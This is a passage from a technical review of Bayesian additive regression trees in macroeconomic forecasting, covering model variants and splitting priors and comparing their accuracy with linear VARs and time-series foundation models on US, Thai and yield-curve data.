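Feeding the point forecast back into the equations gives the correct mean in a linear VAR with known coefficients, but generally not in one built from trees. Suppose a growth equation predicts 0.6 percent if growth in the previous quarter was at least −1 percent and −1.5 percent otherwise, with a noise standard deviation of 1. If growth is now 0.5 percent, the forecast for the next quarter is 0.6, and feeding that back in gives 0.6 again for the quarter after. But about 5.5 percent of simulated paths fall below −1 in the first quarter, and the mean for those paths in the second quarter is −1.5. The correct mean for the second quarter is therefore 0.48. The forecast distribution also develops a longer lower tail, even though every shock is symmetric. Its 5th percentile drops from −1.0 in the first quarter to −1.4 in the second, while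 its 95th stays at 2.2.

The alternative to iterating a one-quarter model is to fit a separate model for each horizon, as *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* does with BART. A four-quarter forecast then comes from regressing growth on data from four quarters earlier, so the errors of a poor one-quarter model don't carry into later quarters. This can also take less computation. Forecasting three series at four horizons requires 12 equations, whereas the iterated method needs all 23 equations of a 23-variable VAR, even to forecast growth alone.

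However, separate models for each horizon do not produce a joint forecast across quarters, so they cannot give the probability of, say, two consecutive quarters of falling output. The errors of successive four-quarter forecasts also share three quarters of shocks, which conflicts with BART's assumption of independent noise.

Iterated forecasts from a linear VAR can explode when the estimated coefficients are slightly too large. Simulated paths from BAVART don't explode, because $F$ cannot leave the range set by the leaf values. The same limit makes BAVART poor at continuing a trend.

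### Four ways to place the trees

Clark and colleagues treat BAVART as a special case of the model $y_t = F(x_t) + G(z_t) + \varepsilon_t$. The variants differ in which function consists of trees and in what $z_t$ contains. In the table, $A$ is a matrix of linear coefficients and $\eta_t = y_t - Ax_t$ is the error of the linear part.

| Model | Equation | What the trees can represent |
|---|---|---|
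| BAVART | $y_t = F(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$ | Any effect of the lags |
| mixBART | $y_t = Ax_t + G(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$ | Departures from a linear VAR |
| errorBART | $y_t = Ax_t + G(\eta_{t-1},\dots,\eta_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$ | Responses to recent errors of the linear part |
| fullBART | $y_{it} = f_i(x_t) + g_i(\varepsilon_{1t},\dots,\varepsilon_{i-1,t}) + \varepsilon_{it}$ | Effects of the lags, and links between shocks that change with their size |

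mixBART adds a linear part to the trees, so the trees do not have to approximate roughly linear effects with many steps. They might leave the linear forecast unchanged in most quarters and subtract a percentage point of growth when credit spreads are wide. The linear part can also continue a trend, but it makes explosive paths possible again.

errorBART can change its forecast quickly after a large surprise. In the two-equation VAR from the background, growth of −10 percent led to a forecast of −2.8 percent for the next quarter, because the linear equation projects part of any slump forward. If the linear part had predicted growth of 0.5 percent, its error was −10.5. The trees can add a positive correction after an error of that size, provided that large negative errors in the sample preceded rebounds. Clark and colleagues had recessions like the one in 2020 in mind. The first such collapse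 in a sample offers no earlier case from which to estimate the correction. The direct effect of one surprise also ends after $p$ quarters, when that error drops out of $z_t$.

fullBART changes the relation between series within a quarter. BAVART multiplies the growth shock by a fixed coefficient, so a shock of −5 has exactly five times the effect of a shock of −1 on unemployment. In fullBART the effect could be close to zero for ordinary shocks and very large for a collapse. Suppose the trees add two points to unemployment when the growth shock is below −2 standard deviations. This happens with a probability of 2.3 percent, so the forecast distribution for unemployment has a small second hump on the right. BAVART's forecast for the next quarter is exactly normal for any single posterior draw, whereas fullBART's can be skewed.

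This flexibility requires a second sum of trees in every equation after the first, and a fixed order of the series. Clark and colleagues also describe their fullBART algorithm as approximate because it does not sample from the exact conditional distributions.

### Trees for the variance

hBART, short for heteroskedastic BART, uses trees for the size of the shocks. Clark and colleagues can combine it with any of the four models above. For a series-specific shock $e_{jt}$, the model is

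$$e_{jt} \sim N\left(0,\ e^{v_j(w_t)}\right), \qquad w_t = (t,\ x_t')'$$

where $v_j$ is a sum of trees that can split on the date $t$ and on all the lags. A split on the date allows a lasting change in volatility, and a split on a credit spread allows volatility to rise whenever credit conditions worsen.

In hBART, this variance can jump when a predictor crosses some thresholds. Such jumps are difficult under stochastic volatility. If surprises to the log-variance have a standard deviation of 0.2, doubling the standard deviation of the shocks within one quarter would take a surprise of about seven standard deviations. But stochastic volatility can respond to turbulence from any source, while hBART can respond only if the lagged data show signs of it. For future quarters, the date is beyond all past thresholds, so its contribution to the variance stays at the latest level. The lags still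 matter because the simulated values for one quarter help determine the variance in the next.

To fit the variance, Clark and colleagues take the logarithm of the squared shock. This turns the model into a sum of trees plus noise with a known but skewed distribution:

$$\log e_{jt}^2 = v_j(w_t) + \log \chi^2_1$$

A mixture of ten normal distributions approximates the noise. Once the algorithm has drawn which of the ten applies to each observation, it can update the variance trees with ordinary backfitting. An earlier method multiplies trees instead of adding them, and its sampler can get stuck when one of many trees produces a volatility close to zero.

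A model for the changing variance may be less necessary when the mean is flexible. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, tree models with constant variance forecast almost as well as those with stochastic volatility. One reason may be that trees explain part of a slump that a linear model has to treat as a large shock. Clark and colleagues also point out that a leaf containing a few outliers has a very uncertain value, which widens the forecast distribution. This helps only when the new quarter falls into such a leaf.

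### Sharing nonlinear effects between series

Estimating a separate nonlinear function for every series is wasteful if many respond to the same conditions in the same way. Clark, Huber and Koop (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors*, related several measures of US output and prices to the excess bond premium, a measure of credit market stress. The estimated output curves looked very similar, all declining as the premium rose. The price curves differed more from one another but still had a common shape.

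Their model, the factor-BART VAR, therefore estimates a few common functions and lets the series share them:

$$y_t = Ax_t + \Lambda_\mu\,\mu(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Each element of $\mu(x_t)$ is a sum of 250 trees, and the loadings in $\Lambda_\mu$ determine how strongly each series responds. If one function falls by 1 when credit stress is high, GDP growth with a loading of 1 falls by one point, and industrial production with a loading of 2.5 falls by 2.5. A series whose loadings are all zero remains linear. For 100 series and five functions, the model has 1,250 trees instead of the 25,000 in mixBART.

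mixBART is the special case in which every series has its own function with a loading of 1. Removing the linear part as well gives BAVART. Clark, Huber and Koop recommend mixBART when the nonlinear effects really do differ from series to series.

The researcher sets a maximum number of functions, and the prior shrinks the loadings on unnecessary ones toward zero. The prior variance of a loading is inversely proportional to the square of its function's position, so loadings on the eighth function have one sixty-fourth the prior variance of those on the first. A second component of the prior can shrink all the loadings for one series, making that series' equation nearly linear.

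The linear coefficients still need careful interpretation because the trees can capture part of a linear effect. If growth responds to its own lag with a slope of 0.3, the model could put 0.2 in the linear part and a step function with an average slope of 0.1 in the trees. The forecasts would be the same, but the coefficient of 0.2 would understate the response. Clark, Huber and Koop correct this after estimation by regressing the tree functions on the lags and moving the linear component into $A$. mixBART has the same ambiguity.

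A simulation study tested the model on data with 16 series and 250 or 500 periods. Three of the five simulated processes contained three nonlinear factors, and the model allowed for up to eight. On these three processes, it beat the same VAR without nonlinear factors by 2.4 to 6.7 points in the joint log score at horizons of one, four and eight periods. On the two linear processes, the difference was between −0.3 and 0.2 points, so allowing for nonlinearity barely affected forecast accuracy when the data were linear.

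The nonlinear simulations favored the model, however, because the series shared their nonlinear functions by design. Two common shocks also produced nearly all the noise, and the noise specific to each series had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Nonlinear patterns are much easier to detect in such data than in real macroeconomic series. Clark, Huber and Koop also report that the model produced better density forecasts than a linear VAR for US data, which is more relevant evidence than the simulations.

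### Which lag should a tree split on?

Huber and Rossini, like Clark and colleagues, use the standard prior in which every predictor is equally likely to appear in a split. Lima and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a VAR. Their data contain 22 series with 13 lags each, or 286 predictors per equation. Under the uniform prior, inflation 13 quarters ago is as likely to be chosen for a split as inflation last quarter, each with a probability of 0.35 percent.

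Linear VARs have long used a more informative prior. The Minnesota prior, which Robert Litterman and coauthors developed around 1980, expects a series to depend mainly on its own recent past. It centers the coefficient on a series' own first lag at one if the series behaves like a random walk and at zero if it is stationary. All other coefficients have a prior mean of zero. In a common form, the prior standard deviations at lag $\ell$ are

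$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\ell^{d}}\ \text{ for own lags}, \qquad \frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\,\sigma_i}{\sigma_j\,\ell^{d}}\ \text{ for lags of series } j \text{ in equation } i$$

A smaller standard deviation means stronger shrinkage. The ratio of the noise levels $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ adjusts for units, because a coefficient on a series with large movements should be smaller. In *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for US macroeconomic data, the linear VARs that generate training data use $\lambda_1 = 0.10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.50$ and $d = 1$. With equal noise levels, the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05 for the first two own lags, and 0.05 and 0.025 for the first two lags of another series.

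Trees have no such coefficients, so a prior has to act on the splitting probabilities instead. Antonio Linero proposed the first step in 2018 with a model known as DART. It treats the probabilities $s_1,\dots,s_K$ of splitting on the $K$ predictors as unknown and gives them a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one:

$$(s_1,\dots,s_K) \sim \text{Dirichlet}\left(\frac{\lambda}{K},\dots,\frac{\lambda}{K}\right)$$

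All predictors start with the same expected probability, but with such small weights a typical draw gives nearly all the probability to a few of them. After each sweep, the algorithm adds the number of splits on each predictor to its weight and draws new probabilities, so predictors already in the trees become more likely to be used again. With $\lambda = 1$ and 300 splits in total, a predictor with ten splits has an expected probability of 3.3 percent, and an unused one has about 0.001 percent. Before the data are considered, the expected number of predictors used in the 300 splits is about six of the 286 under this prior, compared with about 186 under the uniform prior.

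DART does not distinguish between recent and distant lags. Lima and colleagues' Minnesota BART does so through unequal Dirichlet weights:

$$\phi = \frac{\lambda_1}{\ell^2}\ \text{ for own lags}, \qquad \phi = \frac{\lambda_2\,\rho}{\ell^2}\ \text{ for lags of other series}$$

They set $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$. The ratio of the two series' noise variances is $\rho$. The expected probability that a split uses a given predictor is that predictor's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The table uses $\rho = 1$ for every pair, with the 22 series and 13 lags of their data.

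| Lag | Weight, own | Weight, each other series | Expected share of splits, own | Expected share, each other series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.6% | 0.3% |

With these settings, the prior mainly favors recent data and only mildly favors a series' own past. The first three lags of all series together receive 87 percent of the expected splits, up from 23 percent under the uniform prior. A series' own first lag is about 16 times as likely to be chosen for a split as under the uniform prior. But because there are 21 other series, all 13 of its own lags together receive only 8.7 percent of the expected splits, up from 4.5 percent.

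Minnesota BART differs from the linear prior in two other ways. First, it changes where the trees split but still shrinks the leaf values toward zero, so without data the model does not predict that a series will stay at its latest value. Second, the variance ratio $\rho$ is harder to justify because a tree's splits, unlike linear coefficients, do not depend on units. Unless the researcher standardizes the data, measuring another series in percent rather than as a fraction divides its weight by 10,000.

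The depth prior is also worth checking when replicating the model. Lima and colleagues print an exponent of 0.2 but say they follow the usual convention, which is 2. With 0.2, the expected number of nodes per level would keep growing for more than 20 levels, so the printed value is probably a typo.

### Results for 22 US series

Lima and colleagues compared the three splitting priors on quarterly US data from 1965 to 2019. The forecasts started in 2005 and used an expanding estimation sample. They tested each prior with constant variance and with stochastic volatility. The benchmark was a small linear VAR with a Minnesota prior and stochastic volatility.

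In the joint log score, both new priors consistently beat the uniform one, particularly with stochastic volatility. Minnesota BART was better than the sparse prior at every horizon. The results for individual series were less uniform:

| Series | Point forecasts | Density forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Sparse prior better than Minnesota BART | Minnesota BART best |
| Federal funds rate | Minnesota BART better than the sparse prior | Sparse prior best, Minnesota BART second |
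| Consumer price inflation | Minnesota BART better than the sparse prior | Uniform prior with stochastic volatility best beyond the first horizon, Minnesota BART a close second |

Many of the differences in point forecasts were small. For the federal funds rate, the sparse prior gave worse point forecasts than the linear benchmark, despite having the best density forecasts.

The new priors can consistently improve joint forecasts even when results for single series are mixed, because small improvements add up. An average gain of 0.02 in the log score per series and quarter would total about 26 points over 22 series and 60 quarters. That helps someone who needs the whole joint distribution, but a forecaster interested only in inflation would have gained little or nothing from the new priors.

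Comparing the splitting priors with each other is more informative than comparing the tree models with the benchmark. The tree models used 22 series and the benchmark only a few, so any advantage over the benchmark could come from the extra data as well as from the trees. The test period also contains only one deep recession and ends before the pandemic.

Lima and colleagues then varied $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 20 and $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 10. Higher values made the trees use distant lags more often. Multiplying all weights by the same number leaves the expected probabilities unchanged, but larger weights keep the drawn probabilities closer to those expectations, so fewer distant lags end up with a probability near zero. They conclude that good density forecasts need a prior that takes the order of the lags into account, whichever values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ the researcher chooses.

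### Why split counts say little about importance

Researchers often want to know which predictors drive a forecast. The most common measure is the variable inclusion proportion, which *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (Luo and Daniels, 2021) defines as a predictor's share of all splits, averaged over the posterior draws. For example, if 15 of the 300 splits in one draw use last quarter's inflation, its share in that draw is 5 percent.

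Huber and Rossini report split counts for a BAVART model of seven monthly euro-area series with one lag. Each series' own lag appeared 51 to 62 times in its equation, and the lags of other series 27 to 55 times. They conclude that the model is "far from sparse" and that the lags of other series also seem to matter.

The counts are weak evidence for this. In the equation for the three-month interest rate, the rate's own lag accounts for about 21 percent of the splits, compared with 14 percent if the splits were divided equally among the seven predictors. Yet last month's rate is by far the best single predictor of this month's. The counts understate its importance because a split that moves the forecast by a hundredth of a point counts the same as one that moves it by a full point. With 250 trees, many splits barely change the forecast, and the uniform prior spreads these evenly over all predictors.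 The fitting algorithm also accepts useless splits fairly often, as the earlier worked example showed.

Using fewer trees makes the predictors compete for splits, so the split counts are more informative, but it can worsen the forecasts. The counts also remain biased against predictors with few distinct values. Luo and Daniels simulated 500 observations with ten binary and ten continuous predictors and fitted 20 trees. One binary predictor moved the outcome by 10 points and a continuous one by at most 5, but the trees split more often on the continuous one because it has many more possible thresholds. The same bias could hide the importance of a binary recession indicator.

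A more formal method shuffles the outcome many times, refits the model each time and keeps the predictors whose inclusion proportion is higher than chance would explain. In another simulation by Luo and Daniels, the method missed both relevant binary predictors. It is also questionable for time series, because shuffling destroys the outcome's persistence. Two unrelated series that both drift slowly can look connected in a short sample, and comparing the results with those from shuffled data would not reveal the mistake.

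With DART, a simpler rule is to select predictors that appear at least once in half or more of the posterior draws. This rule would make no sense under the uniform prior, because with 300 splits and 286 predictors, each predictor has a 65 percent chance of appearing before the model is fitted. Luo and Daniels found that DART generally selected variables better than the other BART methods, but became less stable when predictors were correlated. Predictors in a VAR are nearly always correlated, so the trees may use one of two similar interest rates in one run and the other in the next.

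For US inflation, the three priors of Lima and colleagues gave very different inclusion probabilities from the same data. The uniform prior spread the probabilities almost evenly. The sparse prior pushed most of them close to zero and ranked inflation's own first lag highest. Under Minnesota BART, the probabilities declined steadily as the lag increased. That decline largely reflects the prior, so it should not count as independent evidence that distant lags are irrelevant.

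Changing a variable and measuring how the forecast responds is more informative than counting splits. Huber and Rossini simulated their euro-area model with and without a shock to economic uncertainty. The shock lowered industrial production by up to about 5 percent, with the largest effect in the second month. Production fell further when they held the short-term interest rate at zero, so that the central bank could not cut it. The model's split counts do not show this difference.

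## Forecasts of growth, inflation and other macroeconomic series against rival methods

Macroeconomic forecasters can choose among hundreds of predictors but usually have only a few decades of data. Prüser (2019), in *Forecasting with many predictors using Bayesian additive regression trees*, tested BART in this situation on nine macroeconomic series and concluded that it was a valuable addition to existing methods for large data sets. In later tests, BART has forecast some series well in some periods, but good linear models have usually matched or beaten it on average.

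### Results for 120 US series

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* has the widest coverage, with 120 monthly US series. The researchers first estimated each model on data from 1960 to 1984, then added one month at a time and forecast up to 12 months ahead. The main evaluation period is 1985–2019. The benchmark is a first-order autoregression, which predicts a series from its latest value. The BART model adds a linear function of the series' past values to the trees.

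The linear rivals are a factor model, which condenses all the series into one common factor and adds it to an autoregression, and a Bayesian VAR with a Minnesota prior. Another rival, a small neural network, uses only a series' own past. The language models of the title are time-series foundation models. Like tabular foundation models, they need no further fitting, but developers train them on time series from many fields. The table gives the median ratio of each model's root mean squared error to the autoregression's, and includes two versions of Chronos, Amazon's foundation model.

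| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.011 | 1.023 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 |

For the typical series, BART was 1 to 2 percent less accurate than the autoregression at every horizon. The linear models were slightly more accurate than the autoregression, though this gain had almost vanished at 12 months. BART's worst results were much worse than theirs, with a largest error ratio of 1.91 at 12 months, compared with 1.16 for the Bayesian VAR.

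In Diebold–Mariano tests on 19 key series, BART was significantly more accurate than the autoregression at the 10 percent level for one series at one month, two at three months, and three at both six and 12 months. The Bayesian VAR was significantly more accurate than the autoregression for nine, 12, six and four series at those horizons. Seven of BART's nine significant gains were for weekly hours and hourly earnings in goods-producing industries, and the factor model had a lower error than BART in all seven cases.

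BART's largest advantage over its rivals was in forecasting payroll employment six months ahead. Its error was 19 percent below the autoregression's, while neither linear model beat the autoregression by more than 1 percent. But BART had almost no advantage for the same series at three or 12 months, so this result may be due to chance. For inflation in consumer spending prices, BART had a lower error than the Bayesian VAR at all four horizons, but it was never significantly better than the autoregression, and the factor model was at least as accurate as BART.

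The foundation models' results are harder to interpret because some of their training data included the series they were forecasting. To see how much this could matter, the researchers re-estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on data through 2022. Both then clearly beat the foundation models they were compared with. Part of Chronos's lead may therefore come from information that no forecaster had at the time. This problem does not affect the comparison between BART and the linear models. The researchers evaluated only point forecasts, so BART could have ranked differently if they had evaluated predictive distributions.

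### Why persistent series are difficult

BART's results depended heavily on the type of series. At three months, its median ratio was 0.92 for labor market series but 1.23 for interest and exchange rates. Its relative error rose with the persistence of the series, meaning how closely each value follows the one before. The Bayesian VAR and the factor model showed no such pattern at one month. More than a quarter of the 120 series were close to a random walk, so they strongly influenced the overall result.

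Goulet Coulombe (2026) explains in *LGB+* why tree methods in general have this difficulty. Much of the predictable movement in a macroeconomic series depends roughly linearly on its past values, and trees approximate that relationship with many steps, which wastes data in a short sample.

A stylized calculation shows how much this can increase forecast error. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the best forecast rises in a straight line by 10 points over the range of the lagged value. With 200 observations, estimating the line's two coefficients adds about 1 percent to the expected squared forecast error. A staircase of ten equal steps requires estimating ten values, which adds about 5 percent. Because each step is one point high, the staircase also misses the line by up to half a point, which adds another 8 percent. For a more persistent series, the line might rise by 40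 points with the same noise. Each step would then be four points high, and the approximation error alone would add 133 percent. More steps would reduce that error but leave less data for each. BART's prior changes the exact numbers but not the basic trade-off.

Adding a linear function of a series' own lags to BART should avoid most of this disadvantage. In the US comparison, BART's forecasts were considerably worse without this linear part, but persistent series remained difficult to forecast even with it.

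BART's one-month forecast error for the federal funds rate was 34 percent above the autoregression's, and the default prior on leaf values may be one reason. The rate ranged over about 18 percentage points between 1960 and 1984. A prior set from that range gives the sum of the trees a prior standard deviation of 4.5 points, although the rate usually changes by less than one point in a month. Because the linear part of the model already explains most of the rate's level, this prior leaves the trees far too much freedom to fit noise. Setting the prior from the residuals of an autoregression would be more suitable.

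Data transformation matters for the same reason. The US study keeps interest rates and the unemployment rate in levels. Forecasting their monthly changes instead would remove much of the persistence and narrow the range that determines the prior. This would remove a disadvantage for BART that has little to do with whether the economy is nonlinear, though BART might still forecast no better than a linear model.

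### Thai inflation before and after 2020

Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, tested BART on short samples with many predictors. They forecast Thai inflation from more than 450 monthly indicators, including commodity prices, exchange rates and Google searches for food prices. No series begins before the late 1990s, and the estimation sample could be as short as 36 months. They compared BART with three factor models and a linear regression with a horseshoe prior on its coefficients, using an autoregression with two lags as the benchmark.

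Over the full evaluation period, BART was the least accurate model at every horizon. Its root mean squared error was 85 percent above the benchmark's at one month and 44 percent above at 12 months, and its CRPS was 60 and 27 percent worse at those horizons. The differences were significant in Diebold–Mariano tests at the 5 percent level for horizons of one to six months and at the 10 percent level for 12 months.

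These averages hide a sharp change over time. The table gives root mean squared errors.

| Period | Autoregression, 1 month | BART, 1 month | Autoregression, 12 months | BART, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| 2020–2021 | 2.19 | 3.02 | 2.07 | 3.41 |
| 2022–2024 | 1.97 | 6.45 | 3.96 | 6.52 |

Before 2019, BART beat the benchmark by 30 percent at one month (significant at the 1 percent level) and by 38 percent at 12 months (significant at the 10 percent level). At 12 months it had the lowest error of all the models. In 2022–2024, BART was significantly worse than the benchmark at every horizon. Those three years account for roughly four fifths of its total squared error at one month, so an evaluation ending in 2018 would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

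BART's density forecasts were less impressive even in the calm period. At one month, their average CRPS was 1.10, only 5 percent better than the benchmark autoregression's 1.16. If a normal forecast distribution has the right spread, its average CRPS is about 0.56 times the root mean squared error, which would be 0.79 for BART and 1.13 for the autoregression. The autoregression's score was close to this value, but BART's was so far above it that its distributions must have been much too wide or much too narrow.

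The autoregressive benchmark also seems weak, so beating it by 30 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Its error was nearly as large one month ahead as three months ahead. Before 2019, a factor-augmented VAR, which models inflation jointly with a few common factors, had a one-month-ahead error 82 percent lower than the benchmark's. In the US comparison, the factor model's largest one-month-ahead gain for any of the 120 series was 23 percent.

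Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri attribute BART's failure to short samples and to relationships that are mostly smooth and close to linear, which lead the trees to fit noise. The model's design probably made this worse. They did not give lagged inflation a separate linear term, and with about 500 predictors the uniform prior gives each predictor only 0.2 percent of the splits. A prior that favors recent lags, such as Minnesota BART's, would have directed more splits to the latest data, although Minnesota BART produced mixed results for individual US series.

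*Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026), a study of trend inflation, reports a similar problem in the same years for random forests, another tree method. They beat standard benchmarks for US inflation in earlier work but forecast poorly in 2020–2022. The Thai results cover only one country and one inflation surge, so they cannot show that BART generally fails in crises, but they do show that its flexibility does not guarantee accurate forecasts during one.

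### The case for a linear model in calm periods

Any smooth relationship is almost straight over a short enough range. Suppose curvature puts a linear forecast off by 0.1 percentage points when a predictor is one standard deviation from its average. If the curvature is constant, the error grows with the square of the distance, reaching 1.6 points at four standard deviations. In calm quarters, when predictors stay near their averages, estimating the curve may make forecasts less accurate than ignoring it.

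*Bayesian nonparametric methods for macroeconomic forecasting* (Marcellino and Pfarrhofer, 2024) compares BART with linear regression on two well-known relationships in US data. The first is between the unemployment gap (unemployment relative to its natural rate) and the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output). Linear regression on the output gap explains 76 percent of the variation in the unemployment gap, and BART explains 81 percent. The second is between the unemployment gap and the difference between actual and expected inflation. Here the unemployment gap explains 4 percent of the variation in the inflation difference with linear regression and 14 percent with BART. These figures measure fit within the sample, and Marcellino and Pfarrhofer suspect that BART's advantage partly reflects overfitting. They consider a linear relationship a good approximation in many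 cases.

They then compared forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and the change in the unemployment rate for the United States (1985–2022) and the euro area (2001–2021). For the euro area, they used the data available at each forecast date. They built VARs from BART, Gaussian processes or linear equations, with four series in the small versions and 14 or 19 in the larger ones. The larger linear VARs with stochastic volatility were hard to beat in both point and density forecasts. BART and the Gaussian processes did particularly well for unemployment in the short run and inflation in the longer run. Some of these gains were concentrated in recessions and other unusual periods, so they are less visible in the full-sample averages.

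The result of such a comparison can depend on how strong the linear rival is. Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues (2025) tested a different nonlinear method in *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model*, which uses Gaussian processes to link a few common factors to many observed series. They jointly forecast US output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate from 1992 to 2023. Their benchmark was a linear model with four factors and stochastic volatility. The table shows how much the best nonlinear version reduced the energy score.

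| Evaluation period | One quarter ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2007 | 1% | 5% |
| 1992–2019 | about 9% | about 6% |
| 1992–2023 | nearly 14% | about 6% |

Before the financial crisis, the nonlinear versions offered almost no gain one quarter ahead. Using two factors instead of four improved the linear model by 4 percent over the same period, more than any nonlinear version did. A researcher who had tested only the four-factor benchmark could have credited nonlinearity with a small gain and missed the larger one from using fewer factors.

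### Whether nonlinearity pays in crises and at long horizons

The results of Chernis and colleagues also support the main argument for nonlinear models, because the models' short-run gains grew when the evaluation included the financial crisis and the pandemic. Two years ahead, the gain of about 5 percent was significant even in the calm period before 2008, while the two-factor linear model improved on the benchmark by only 2 percent. Small nonlinear effects may be negligible over one quarter but accumulate as each quarter's forecast becomes part of the next.

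Studies of BART itself also support this view. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer found that BART and Gaussian processes predicted the recent surge in US inflation well. Huber and colleagues found that trees estimated current GDP much better than a linear model during the pandemic, and Clark and colleagues report gains in the tails of the forecast distribution.

But in the US monthly comparison, BART had no general advantage at long horizons. Its median error at 12 months was 2 percent above the autoregression's. Housing boomed and collapsed during the evaluation period. For housing series, BART's median error at 12 months was 5 percent above the autoregression's, while the Bayesian VAR's was 14 percent below it. Google's foundation model TimesFM reduced the error by 44 percent, but its training data included the collapse.

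Differences between the models may explain part of this disagreement. The US monthly study and the Thai study fitted a separate BART regression for each horizon. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer instead iterated their VARs, which lets nonlinear effects accumulate. They also used at most 19 series, compared with 120 in the US monthly study and about 500 predictors for Thailand. A smaller set makes splits on irrelevant predictors less likely.

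The inflation history in the sample may matter as much. The US data used by Marcellino and Pfarrhofer begin in 1959, so their trees could be trained on the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s before forecasting the surge after the pandemic. The Thai data begin in the late 1990s and include fewer months of comparable inflation. No study has separated these explanations by changing one feature at a time on the same data and evaluation period.

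Linear models can also forecast poorly after a crisis. Goulet Coulombe developed a boosting method that combines linear terms with trees and can separate their contributions to each forecast. In 2007–2019, its error for US unemployment one quarter ahead was 33 percent lower than an autoregression's, mainly because of the linear terms. After the pandemic, the linear terms worsened forecasts for several measures of real activity. After interest rates rose in 2022, they indicated a recession that did not occur.

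The treatment of 2020 can also change how the models rank. In a separate evaluation of 2020–2022, the US monthly comparison excluded forecasts made from March to June 2020 because the outliers would have dominated the results. Even so, all the models struggled to beat the autoregression. Excluding those months gives a better measure of accuracy in ordinary times, but it removes the kind of event for which many forecasters want a nonlinear model. Reporting the results both ways would show how much of a model's advantage comes from a few months.

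*Predictive density combination using Bayesian machine learning* (Chernis et al., 2025) used Bayesian trees to combine density forecasts from other sources, so that a forecaster does not have to choose one model for all conditions. The method improved the accuracy of euro area GDP growth forecasts when applied to professional forecasters' predictions, and of US inflation forecasts when applied to those from many simple regressions. Because the trees combine existing forecasts, they do not have to learn the dynamics of growth or inflation from scratch, the task in which persistence and short samples cause the most trouble.

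## Forecasts of interest rates, stock returns and volatility

In the US monthly comparison, BART forecast the level of the federal funds rate much worse than an autoregression did. Huber and Rossini had more success forecasting US Treasury yields with BAVART. They forecast monthly changes in yields instead of levels, which removes much of the persistence that trees model poorly.

### The yield curve and its three factors

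A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by holding it to maturity, and the yield curve shows how yields vary with maturity. Because yields at neighboring maturities move closely together, a few factors can describe the whole curve. The Nelson–Siegel model uses three, called level ($L_t$), slope ($S_t$) and curvature ($C_t$). The yield at a maturity of $a$ months is

$$i_t(a) = L_t + \frac{1-e^{-\gamma a}}{\gamma a}\,S_t + \left(\frac{1-e^{-\gamma a}}{\gamma a}-e^{-\gamma a}\right)C_t$$

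Huber and Rossini set $\gamma$ to 0.0609, a standard value. A rise in the level factor moves all yields by the same amount. The slope factor mainly moves short-term yields, because its weight is 0.71 at one year and 0.14 at ten years. The curvature factor has its largest weight at about 30 months. With a level of 5, a slope of −2 and a curvature of 0, the one-year yield is 3.58 percent and the ten-year yield is 4.73 percent.

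### Trees on factors or on yields

Huber and Rossini tried two versions of BAVART. The factor version estimates the three factors for each month by least squares, forecasts them with trees and converts the forecasts back into yields with the formula. The direct version gives each of six yields, with maturities from one to 15 years, its own sum of trees. It needs twice as many trees, but it can forecast a movement at one maturity that does not fit the three-factor shape.

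The benchmark is a linear VAR for the three factors, with a Minnesota prior and stochastic volatility. The first table gives mean squared errors relative to this benchmark for July 2006 to December 2019.

| Maturity | Factors, 1 month | Direct, 1 month | Factors, 3 months | Direct, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3 years | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 years | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
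| 7 years | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 years | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 15 years | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In forecasts one month ahead, the factor version had the lowest error of all 11 models for seven-, ten- and 15-year yields. Other nonlinear models were better for one- and three-year yields. Huber and Rossini suspect that the factor version did well at longer maturities because long-term yields varied more after the financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve bought bonds to push them down. The gains almost disappeared in forecasts three months ahead.

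The ranking is different for the CRPS, which evaluates the whole predictive distribution:

| Maturity | Factors, 1 month | Direct, 1 month | Factors, 3 months | Direct, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 3 years | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 5 years | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 7 years | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10 years | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
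| 15 years | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

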